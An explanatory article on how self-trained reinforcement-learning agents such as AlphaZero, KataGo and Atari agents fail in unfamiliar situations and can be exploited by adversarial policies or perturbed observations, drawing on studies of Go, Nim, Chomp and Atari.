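# Adversarial attacks on self-trained reinforcement-learning agents through unfamiliar situations

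## How self-trained agents learn and where an attacker can reach them

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behavior to raise that score. Some agents learn without any human examples. They practice against copies of themselves, as several of the strongest Go programs did, or inside a physics simulator, as walking robots often do. An adversarial attack on an agent is a deliberate attempt to make it fail. In one kind of attack, someone steers a trained agent into a situation that its practice did not prepare it for, and the agent makes a serious mistake even though it performs extremely well elsewhere.

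Attackers of machine-learning systems often tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. An image classifier, for example, learns from a fixed collection of labeled pictures, and anyone who can add doctored pictures to that collection can change what it learns. An agent that practices against itself generates its own experience as it trains instead of learning from a fixed collection, and its weaknesses can come from what that experience left out.

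### Policies, rewards and values

At every step the agent receives an observation, such as the layout of a board or the angles of a robot's joints. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. The environment then changes and may return a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The aim of training is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In many games the only reward comes at the end, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which doesn't show whether a particular move was good. Agents therefore usually also learn a value estimate, which predicts future reward from the current situation. In Go, this amounts to predicting who will win.

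Go, chess and rock-paper-scissors are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Such games suit self-play, in which an agent learns by playing current or past copies of itself, because one network can often play both sides. In Murphy's chess example, a policy that has learned to play White can also choose Black's moves if the two armies are swapped in the description of the board. To the learner, the opponent is then part of the environment, so ordinary methods for training a single agent apply. Attackers later use the same simplification by treating the finished agent as part of their own training environment.

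### The AlphaZero training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Given only the rules of each game, AlphaZero started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. Later Go programs, including the open-source KataGo, adopted its training loop.

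Training begins with a neural network whose weights are random, so its outputs are useless at first. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move (its policy) and a number for the expected result (its value estimate).

A tree search then improves on the network's proposal by simulating many continuations from the current position. At each step, it favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to positions with high value estimates, and moves it has tried only a few times. When a continuation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move on the way there. Each continuation counts as one visit, and the usual measure of how much searching a Go program does is the number of visits it makes before playing each move. When the search ends,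 each candidate move's share of the visits becomes its improved probability. For example, if the network gave a move a 10% probability, but the continuations through it turned out well and drew 400 of 800 visits, its new probability is 50%.

The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result. Every position in the game now carries two labels, the search's probabilities and the final outcome, and training pulls the network toward both by reducing this quantity:

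l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the outcome (−1, 0 or +1) and v is the value estimate, so the first term grows as the estimate gets further from the outcome. The second term grows as the network's move probabilities p get further from the search's probabilities π. The last term, with a small constant c, discourages large network weights θ. The updated network then plays the next games. Repeating this cycle improves the network because network and search together play somewhat better than the network alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes the result as a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones.

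According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), AlphaZero's training data form a queue in which better self-play games replace earlier ones.

### What the agent has and has not seen

The agent's training data consists of the situations it visited in its own play. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. Go has about 10^172 possible states, according to earlier work on the size of games cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). Even if no position was repeated, AlphaZero trained on fewer than one in 10^162 of the possible states.

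Most games of Go soon reach a position that has never occurred before, and Go programs still play very well because their networks apply what they learned from similar positions. A position is therefore not dangerous just because it is new. A situation is out-of-distribution for an agent if the agent's training included few or no situations like it. Which situations count as alike depends on the network and is hard to tell in advance.

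Self-play leaves such gaps fairly systematically. Both players are the same competent program, so the games consist of positions that competent play produces. Positions that arise only when one side plays strangely become rarer as the program improves, but an attacker can easily bring them about.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe what looks like a case of this in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained their own version of AlphaZero on Go and then trained a second program to beat it. The second program kept playing until the board was almost full. AlphaZero then passed, which ended the game in a loss, although it had estimated that it was certain to win. Their best guess is that AlphaZero had seen boards like this only at the very start of its training, and that later training had overwritten what it learned from them. In one instance, search lowered the estimated value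 of passing to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 a win, but passing had already collected so many visits that the program chose it anyway. The failure is less serious than it sounds, since human players would have removed the dead stones before counting and AlphaZero would have won. But it does show how an error in the network can persist despite the search that is supposed to correct it.

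### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Game theory has a measure of how much an opponent can gain from a player's weakness, and for rock-paper-scissors it can be computed by hand. In this example, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% faces several different opponents.

| Opponent | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average score |
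|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 31.25% | 31.25% | 0 |
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, the strategy that scores highest against this one fixed opponent. Mixing in other moves, which score lower, would reduce the average score.

Unlike the rock-heavy player, a player who chooses each option a third of the time holds every opponent to an average score of zero. If both players use this strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Exploitability is how much more a best response gains against a policy than it would gain against perfect play. It is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 for the rock-heavy player and zero for the even mixture. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Perfect play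 in this sense avoids losing on average, but it may not take advantage of a weak opponent. Timbers and colleagues point out that the even mixture only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every time.

In the first row of the table, the rock-heavy player averages zero against its own copy, as any player would, because two identical players in a symmetric game win equally often. The self-play score therefore cannot reveal the weakness. Games against earlier versions reveal it only if one of those versions happened to lean toward paper. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new network replaced the best previous one only after winning 55% of their games. That test guards against getting worse relative to earlier versions, but it doesn't measure how the network would do against a style of play that none of them tried.

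The table also contains a cycle. Always-paper beats the rock-heavy player, the rock-heavy player beats always-scissors, and always-scissors beats always-paper. Such results are called non-transitive, and no ranking from best to worst can represent them. An opponent can therefore beat a particular agent without being good at the game in general. Always-paper, for example, beats the rock-heavy player on average but loses to anyone who notices the pattern.

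Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into two components. In the transitive component, the difference between two agents' ratings gives the result. In the cyclic component, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others. Most games have both. Self-play relies on the transitive component because it assumes that a new version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Where the cyclic component is large, training can cycle, with the agent improving against one opponent while getting worse against another.

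### What idealized self-play guarantees

Some idealized forms of self-play are guaranteed to converge. The classic example is fictitious play, in which each player tallies the opponent's past choices and plays a best response to their average. Murphy explains that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the resulting average strategy shrinks to zero. Murphy adds that self-play itself provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games such as Go, where both players can see everything.

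Practical training does not meet the conditions of these proofs. The guarantee for fictitious play covers the average of all past strategies, but developers commonly release the latest network. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) ran fictitious play for 20,000 steps on matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Each player's average was 50.25% heads, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But at every step, the player's current strategy was to show one particular side with certainty, so an opponent who knew which side would have won every time.

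In another of Garrido-Merchán's runs, two players learned rock-paper-scissors from each other with a different rule, which shifts probability toward choices that have earned high rewards. They started close to equilibrium but moved steadily away from it over 2,000 steps, as one player's share of rock fell from 40% to 13.8%. The win rate stayed flat because the two strategies rotated together, while the exploitability of the current strategies rose. *GARIP* (2026), which proposes a corrected form of self-play, reports that after 5,000 steps of rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play scored 1.999 on a scale that adds up both players' exploitability and has a maximum of 2. Fictitious play reached 0.0247 and the corrected method 0.0003, so the problem has good solutions in a game this small.

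*DiffFP* (2025), a paper on self-play for continuous control tasks such as driving, states that convergence requires reinforcement learning to produce a best response at every round. In practice, cycles, local optima and networks that cannot express the right strategy hinder this. In Go, the main obstacle is the number of states. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that one modified training method reaches an approximate equilibrium in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. But Go has 10^172 states, so even a running time proportional to that number is infeasible, and a Go program has to generalize to nearly all of them from the few it visited.

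Developers can save past versions of the agent and draw opponents from that pool. Murphy recommends this to reduce overfitting to the current version, but notes that agents trained this way remain open to attack. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that defeat KataGo, a Go program that beats human professionals, even though the adversaries lose to most amateurs. There had been good reason to expect Go programs to be safe, because Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. On that view, cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, should be a problem for beginners and fade near the top.

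### What an attacker can see and change

A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change, what resources they have, and when they act. An attacker who acts during training can tamper with what the agent learns from, as in data poisoning. An attacker who acts after training faces a finished agent, the victim, whose policy normally no longer changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption in *Adversarial Policies* by pointing out that it is standard practice in safety-critical systems to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. However, a frozen victim learns nothing from its defeats, and the attacker can try again as often as their resources allow.

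Freezing the victim also turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat its replies as part of the environment and train an adversary with standard reinforcement learning. The trained adversary is an approximate best response to the victim. Its winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better attack may exist.

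A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Timbers and colleagues could exploit their chess agent after it had trained for 50,000 steps, but not after 100,000 or more. They think the attacking program had nothing to learn from because it found no way to win at first. The stronger agent may have been just as exploitable by an attacker with a better starting point.

Attackers can have different levels of access to the victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which change to the input would shift the output most. Wang and colleagues use the term gray-box for an attacker who can feed the network any input and read its outputs but can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access. With black-box access, which Gleave and colleagues chose, the attacker sees only the victim's actions. Attacking a victim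 that the adversary never faced in training is harder still, because success depends on different agents sharing the same weakness.

What the attacker can change matters even more. Most early work on attacking these agents let the attacker change the victim's observations directly, for instance by slightly altering the pixels of an image. Gleave and colleagues object that an attacker usually lacks this power. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Their attacker controls only an opponent that shares the victim's environment. An adversarial policy is an adversary that is restricted to legal moves and wins by provoking the victim's mistakes.

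The attacker may also choose the situation in which the victim has to act. This is realistic for a robot, since anyone can put it down on a different floor, but more contentious in a board game. Lan and colleagues (2022) added two stones to Go positions and got KataGo to play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues consider the setup unrealistic. The network's input also includes the recent moves, and the altered record made it look as if KataGo had just played a poor move that it never made. They add that an attacker who can force moves on an opponent has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

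The amount of computation an attack needs also matters. With enough computing power, someone could beat any imperfect Go program by training a stronger one, and Wang and colleagues hesitate to call that an attack. They track how much computation the adversary needs, and they look for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. Timbers and colleagues give another reason to measure computation. A chess agent that always resigns and a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play have the same exploitability, because a best response beats both of them every time. They differ in how much training an opponent needs to learn to beat them.

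## Failures with no attacker: simplified Atari games and Nim

Trained agents also make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. Researchers find these mistakes by changing the agent's surroundings slightly or by comparing its moves with a known perfect strategy.

### Atari agents on easier versions of their games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, are a standard test for reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen, presses the buttons and learns from the score. Researchers usually test an agent on the same game it trained on, so a high score isn't evidence that it could handle even a small change. Some earlier studies made the games harder after training, but a lower score on a harder game proves little, since people would also do worse.

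Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made Atari games easier. They reasoned that a player who had learned the intended skills should do at least as well on a simpler version. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while each game ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a highway, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs toward her joey, they removed the monkeys and the coconuts that can kill her. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating blocks of ice, they lined the blocks up and held them still. Other variations only changed colors.

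The researchers tested agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with no further training, on 17 games and one to four variations of each. For comparison, they recruited people online and assigned each person one game. Participants practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. The analysis covers 128 people and 15 games.

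The table gives average scores before and after some of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are two widely used training methods. The second column covers PPO agents that saw masks of the objects on the screen instead of the full picture.

| Game and change | PPO, full picture | PPO, object masks | IMPALA, full picture | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
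| Boxing: player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
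| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 5,195 → 281 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Every training method lost much of its performance over the full set of variations. IMPALA held up best among the agents that worked from the full image. Its average across the variations stayed above expert human level, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. SCoBots, agents that choose actions using a decision tree over the positions and properties of objects, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15. Color changes barely affected agents that worked from objects, but most gameplay changes still affected them.

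People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Blüml and colleagues suspect that the Ms. Pac-Man drop came from fatigue or from habits that suited only the old maze.

Blüml and colleagues compare changes in performance, measuring each score relative to that of an agent that presses buttons at random, which is about −20.6 in Pong. PPO went from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a drop of 85%, while people went from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%. PPO's score of −15 in the changed game was still close to the human average of −12.2, because PPO had been nearly perfect and people with half an hour of practice are poor at Pong.

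Practice may explain part of the human gains, because everyone played the variation last. Some games had as few as eight players, and the uncertainty ranges before and after the change overlap widely in Pong, though not at all in Freeway and Kangaroo. Not every simplification hurt every agent. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000, while PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,000. The study shows that high scores in training often fail to carry over to easier versions, but the effect depends heavily on the agent and the change.

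### Shortcuts and wrong goals

Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, cues that happened to work during training but have no necessary connection to the task. The clearest case is Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Quentin Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that trained agents relied on this cue. When the modified game freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball is traveling toward the agent, the agent misses the ball even though it is still visible.

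The usual tools for explaining a network's decisions did not reveal this. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were playing properly. Only changing the game showed whether it was.

Researchers had already tried to prevent such problems by varying the training levels. CoinRun, a platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2019, generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. But the coin was always at the far right end. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but they had learned to go right instead of to collect the coin, a failure Langosco and colleagues called goal misgeneralization. Training on thousands of different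 levels had not prevented it, because going right led to the coin in all of them.

Kangaroo may be a similar case. Players also score by punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritize this over reaching the joey. With no monkeys to punch, PPO and IMPALA scored nothing, even though the path to the joey was completely safe.

### The rule for winning at Nim

An agent's moves in Nim can be checked against the best move in every position, which isn't possible in the Atari experiments because nobody knows the best action on every screen. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any given position. Chess and Go are partisan games, because each player plays only their own pieces or stones.

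A short calculation called the nim-sum shows who is winning. The piles are written in binary, and each column of the nim-sum is 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. With piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

The nim-sum is 010 in binary, or 2. The player to move wins by making it zero, which here means changing only the twos column. Only the pile of 3 has a 1 in that column. Changing that digit to 0 leaves one counter in the pile, so the winning move takes two counters from the pile of 3. This is the only winning move, because making the same change to the pile of 4 or 5 would require adding counters.

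This works because any move from a nim-sum of zero changes one pile, which changes the parity of at least one column and makes the nim-sum nonzero. From any nonzero nim-sum, some move restores zero. A player who leaves zero every time will eventually leave the empty board, which also has a nim-sum of zero, and so takes the last counter.

Neural networks often have trouble learning to compute parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Changing the count by one reverses the answer, so an approximate count doesn't help. Partial information doesn't help either. Suppose a Nim player can see piles of 4 and 5 but not the third pile. The position is lost if the hidden pile is 1 and won otherwise. With visible piles of 4 and 6, it is lost only if the hidden pile is 2. If every size is equally likely, seeing two of the piles doesn't help the player judge who is probably winning. In chess or Go,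 someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess.

### Learning stalls as the board grows

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on three versions of Nim. The smallest started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The second added a pile of 11, and the third added piles of 11 and 13. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026.

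Nim with five, six and seven piles has 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions respectively, far fewer than Go. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly with five piles and more slowly with six, and with seven it had largely stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

Zhou and Riis also checked the network against the nim-sum. The move it rated most probable was correct far more often than a random choice with five piles, but hardly more often with seven. The value network, which predicts the winner, was right about 90% of the time with five piles, over 60% with six and around 50% with seven.

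A network that called every position a win would match the 90% accuracy. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing, because for any sizes of the first four piles, exactly one size of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero. The results for choosing moves are better evidence of what the program learned.

On the opening Nim board, with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the policy network gives 97.9% probability to the winning move, which is to take the whole pile of 9. If an opponent moves first and takes two counters from the pile of 7, the piles become 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The program can now win by cutting the 9 to 2, but the policy network gives 97.4% to cutting it to 1, which loses. The value network correctly rates that move as a loss, but the search still rarely tries the winning move. It does so about once in 65,536 visits and about nine times in 4.2 million.

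This position is one move from the start. The trained program would almost never make that opening move itself, so the position probably came up rarely in its later practice games. The opponent's move was a mistake, but it still led the program to give up a winning position.

More search can sometimes make up for a poor network. In one position with six piles, the four moves the network rated highest all lost, but the search settled on the winning move after 65,536 visits. With seven piles, the network gave the search almost no guidance. On the opening board, it rated all moves about equally and predicted roughly even odds of winning after each one. Cutting the pile of 13 to 2 wins, but this move received only 0.65% of more than four million visits, so the search gave the network nothing useful to imitate.

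### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the game's normal starting position. An expert plays the best move in every position that can legally arise.

Their example is a Nim board with one pile of 2 and a hundred piles of 1. The winning opening is to take both counters from the larger pile. Every move after that removes one pile of 1, so the opponent runs out of moves first. A program that has memorized the opening wins every time without counting, and those wins would not teach it to check whether the number of single counters is odd or even. If it had to take over a game with the pile of 2 still there and 57 single counters left, it would need to know that 57 is odd and take only one counter from the pile of 2.

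No adversary could beat a true champion from the normal opening, however strange the adversary's moves. But Zhou and Riis measure progress toward champion play by the program's rating against its predecessors. This is a much weaker test because the predecessors rarely lead the program into unfamiliar positions.

### Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, July 2026) repeated this kind of test on two other games for which a solver can calculate perfect play: Connect Four, which is partisan, and Chomp, which is impartial. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top left square loses.

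On square Chomp boards, the AlphaZero-style program matched the solver on every winning turn. These boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing one, leaving a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. Non-square boards have no rule this simple, and the program did much worse on them. It made at least one mistake in every one of its 60 test games on either rectangular board.

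Kong and colleagues then labeled some of the program's training positions with the solver's best moves. The table shows how often each version chose a best move in full games from the normal start and in positions reached through random moves.

| Game | Full games, self-play only | Full games, with solver labels | Random positions, self-play only | Random positions, with solver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
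| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

On the larger Chomp board, the program played all 60 full games perfectly with the solver's help, but it missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect games may never reach such positions, so the program gets little practice in them. The sample is small, though, and the smaller board showed the opposite pattern, with mistakes in 26 of 60 full games but none in 34 random positions.

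In Connect Four, the self-taught program's first mistake came within the first two moves on average. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, because the solver ranks a fast win above a slow one. But one example game swung repeatedly between won, drawn and lost positions, which never happens in perfect play. Even with the solver's labels, no full game of Connect Four was free of mistakes.

The experiment also points to a problem in the training signal. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, the position is still labeled a win, and the network learns that it was good. This happened in 14.4% of the lost positions in the self-taught Connect Four games. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network trained on parity doing no better than random guessing.

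### Three causes of brittleness

These failures have at least three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

The agent may have rarely or never visited the situation. Zhou and Riis tested how much this matters in Nim by replacing the neural networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position and can't generalize from one to another. With five piles, the tables' accuracy rose as training covered more positions, eventually reaching about 80%. The remaining errors occurred without a network, and missing experience probably accounts for many of them. Training on a wider range of positions should reduce such errors, at least in a game small enough to cover.

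The agent may also have learned a shortcut that fits everything it saw in training. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle and following the ball lead to nearly the same actions, so more ordinary games would not correct the mistake. The agent would have to practice in games where the two call for different actions. The agent's input also matters. PPO agents that saw object masks trained on the same ordinary Pong and still scored 12 when the opponent froze, while PPO agents that saw the full picture scored −15. A shortcut usually shows up only in a situation that training left out, so these two causes often occur together.

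Finally, the network may fail to learn the rule that the game requires, even where it has plenty of experience. In five-pile Nim, the lookup tables chose the right move about twice as often as the network did under otherwise identical training. Since the tables had similar experience, a lack of practice can't explain the difference. Zhou and Riis attribute it to parity. To test this, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain piles and could take counters only from those. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time so that one's own piles last longer. The program learned this within ten rounds of training. This result fits their explanation but doesn't isolate parity as the cause, because the new game is far easier than Nim in every respect.

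Networks can represent the nim-sum, at least in small games. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network for Nim with three piles of up to seven counters, whose weights were constructed directly instead of learned. A complete check of the possible games found that it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. At that size, the difficulty lies in getting training to find the right weights. The results with the solver's labels in Chomp suggest the same, since the labels greatly improved play without any change to the network's design.

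Giving the network different information can also help. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), Riis's follow-up on Nim, proposes showing it the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose the program has just left piles of 1, 4 and 5, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. That changes the fours and twos columns. The program can change the same columns back by cutting the 4 to 2, without calculating the whole nim-sum. This works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it helps a program that is already playing perfectly to continue, but not one that takes over a game at an arbitrary point. In Chomp, Kong and colleagues found that adding recent positions either didn't improve play or made it worse, perhaps because one move can remove a large part of the board, leaving no simple change to reverse.

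### Whether Nim is a special case

Zhou and Riis chose Nim because it is hard, so their results may prove little about other games. Neural networks were already known to struggle with parity, and few real tasks depend on getting every digit right. Zhou and Riis concede that they tried only a small range of designs. For example, their network read the piles in order, although the order makes no difference in Nim. They present the work as a diagnosis of what goes wrong, not as a proof that AlphaZero-style programs can never master the game.

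Part of their defense is a theorem that every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single pile of Nim. The theorem shows that Nim is central to its class, but it doesn't show that every game in the class is equally hard to learn, because finding the size of the equivalent pile may be easy in one game and extremely difficult in another.

Zhou and Riis's chess examples, which bear more directly on the objection, involve Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program trained in the AlphaZero style. In a position they composed to work like a small game of Nim, Leela's network gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move. The search corrected this almost immediately, so the weakness would not have affected play. A more serious failure occurred in a position from a real game against the chess program Stockfish. Leela could have forced checkmate in five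 moves, but its search failed to find the winning line after examining more than a million positions. Conventional chess programs find such checkmates almost instantly. This example shows that search can fail to correct a blind spot, but parity had no obvious part in it, so it does not show that the cause is the same as in Nim.

The best answer to the objection is that agents also fail in games that nobody chose for their parity. Connect Four is partisan, yet the self-taught program departed from perfect play almost immediately. The Atari agents failed after a change of color. Nim's difficulty may well be unusual, but it is not unusual for agents to score highly in familiar situations and make bad mistakes in similar ones.

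The Nim results don't necessarily explain other failures. For example, they don't establish that parity is why Go programs misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, says in its summary of the research that the results do not diminish self-play's record in chess and Go, and presents them as a guide to where current methods can struggle.

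## Altered observations and blocked actions

The Atari and Nim agents failed in situations that nobody had designed as attacks. An attacker who can tamper with an agent while it runs can search for the change that reduces its performance most. The attacker may alter what the agent observes, often too slightly for a person to notice, or remove some of the actions it can choose from.

### From image classifiers to Atari games

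Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. A carefully chosen change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the screen images given to agents trained to play Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. The agents saw the screen as brightness values between 0 and 1. Changing each value by at most 0.001 often cut an agent's score by half or more. Another version made large changes to only a few pixels. In Pong, this drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

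Changes computed for one agent also hurt others trained on the same game, even though each agent gathers different experience and may come to rely on different features of the screen. In most games, the changes also hurt agents that had learned by a different method, though the damage was smaller. An attacker can therefore train a substitute agent and compute the changes on it, without needing the victim's weights.

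### Why tiny changes add up

To see how such small changes can matter, suppose a simple policy chooses between two actions by adding up 100 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. It chooses the first action if the sum is positive and the second if it is negative. The sum is currently 0.5, so it chooses the first.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a weight of +1 by 0.01 and raises every input with a weight of −1 by 0.01. Each change reduces the sum by 0.01, so all 100 changes reduce it by 1.0. The sum falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the policy chooses the second action.

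Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift in the sum is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. The choice flips only if at least 76 of the 100 changes push in the harmful direction, which has a probability of about one in 11 million.

In a weighted sum of n inputs with equal weights, the worst change shifts the output √n times as much as a typical random change of the same size. The Atari agents received four 84 × 84 images at a time, which is 28,224 numbers, so √n is 168. A neural network often behaves like a weighted sum when the changes to its input are small. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues used, relies on this. It calculates how the network's output responds to each input, then moves every input by the same small amount in the harmful direction.

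Training with random noise therefore prepares an agent poorly for such an attack, because noise almost never produces the harmful combination. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with optimized attacks on four agents that control simulated robots from camera images and plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The most robust agent, R2-Dreamer, scored 0.82 out of 1 under random noise on one set of ten tasks, averaged over several sizes of change. Under five kinds of optimized attack, it scored between 0.35 and 0.42.

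### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues altered every frame, but in Pong a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another, which usually means the choice matters. They subtracted the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and altered the frame only if the difference exceeded a threshold. Across five Atari games, altering a quarter of the frames this way did as much damage as altering all of them.

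They also showed that an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen place. A neural network predicted future frames, and a planning program searched for a sequence of actions that would end near the target. The attacker then altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first planned action, and planned again from wherever the agent ended up. The agent reached the target more than 70% of the time.

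Attacking at fixed intervals is much less effective, at least against agents with a memory. On four of the robot tasks, R2-Dreamer averaged 0.52 when Zhang and colleagues attacked every frame, but 0.93 when they attacked every fourth frame, even though they attacked about as often as Lin and colleagues did. This comparison is loose because the agents and tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking the first half of an episode did more harm (an average score of 0.71) than attacking the second half (0.78). They suggest that early errors stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops.

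### The worst case over a whole episode

The standard formulation asks for the most harmful set of alterations over an entire episode. In each true state s, the attacker shows the agent a different observation h(s). No component of h(s), such as a joint angle or a pixel, may differ from its true value by more than a small limit ε. The attacker chooses h to solve:

minimize E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where the action at each step t is drawn from π(· | h(sₜ))

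Here π is the agent's policy, Rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The attacker changes only what the agent sees, so the environment still responds to the true state and the action taken.

The fast gradient sign method doesn't solve this problem, because it uses only the current step. Suppose one alteration makes a walking robot waste a step and lose 5 points. Another doesn't reduce the score immediately, but it shifts the robot's weight so that it falls ten steps later and loses the 500 points it would have earned in the rest of the episode. An attacker who considers only the immediate effect will choose the first alteration.

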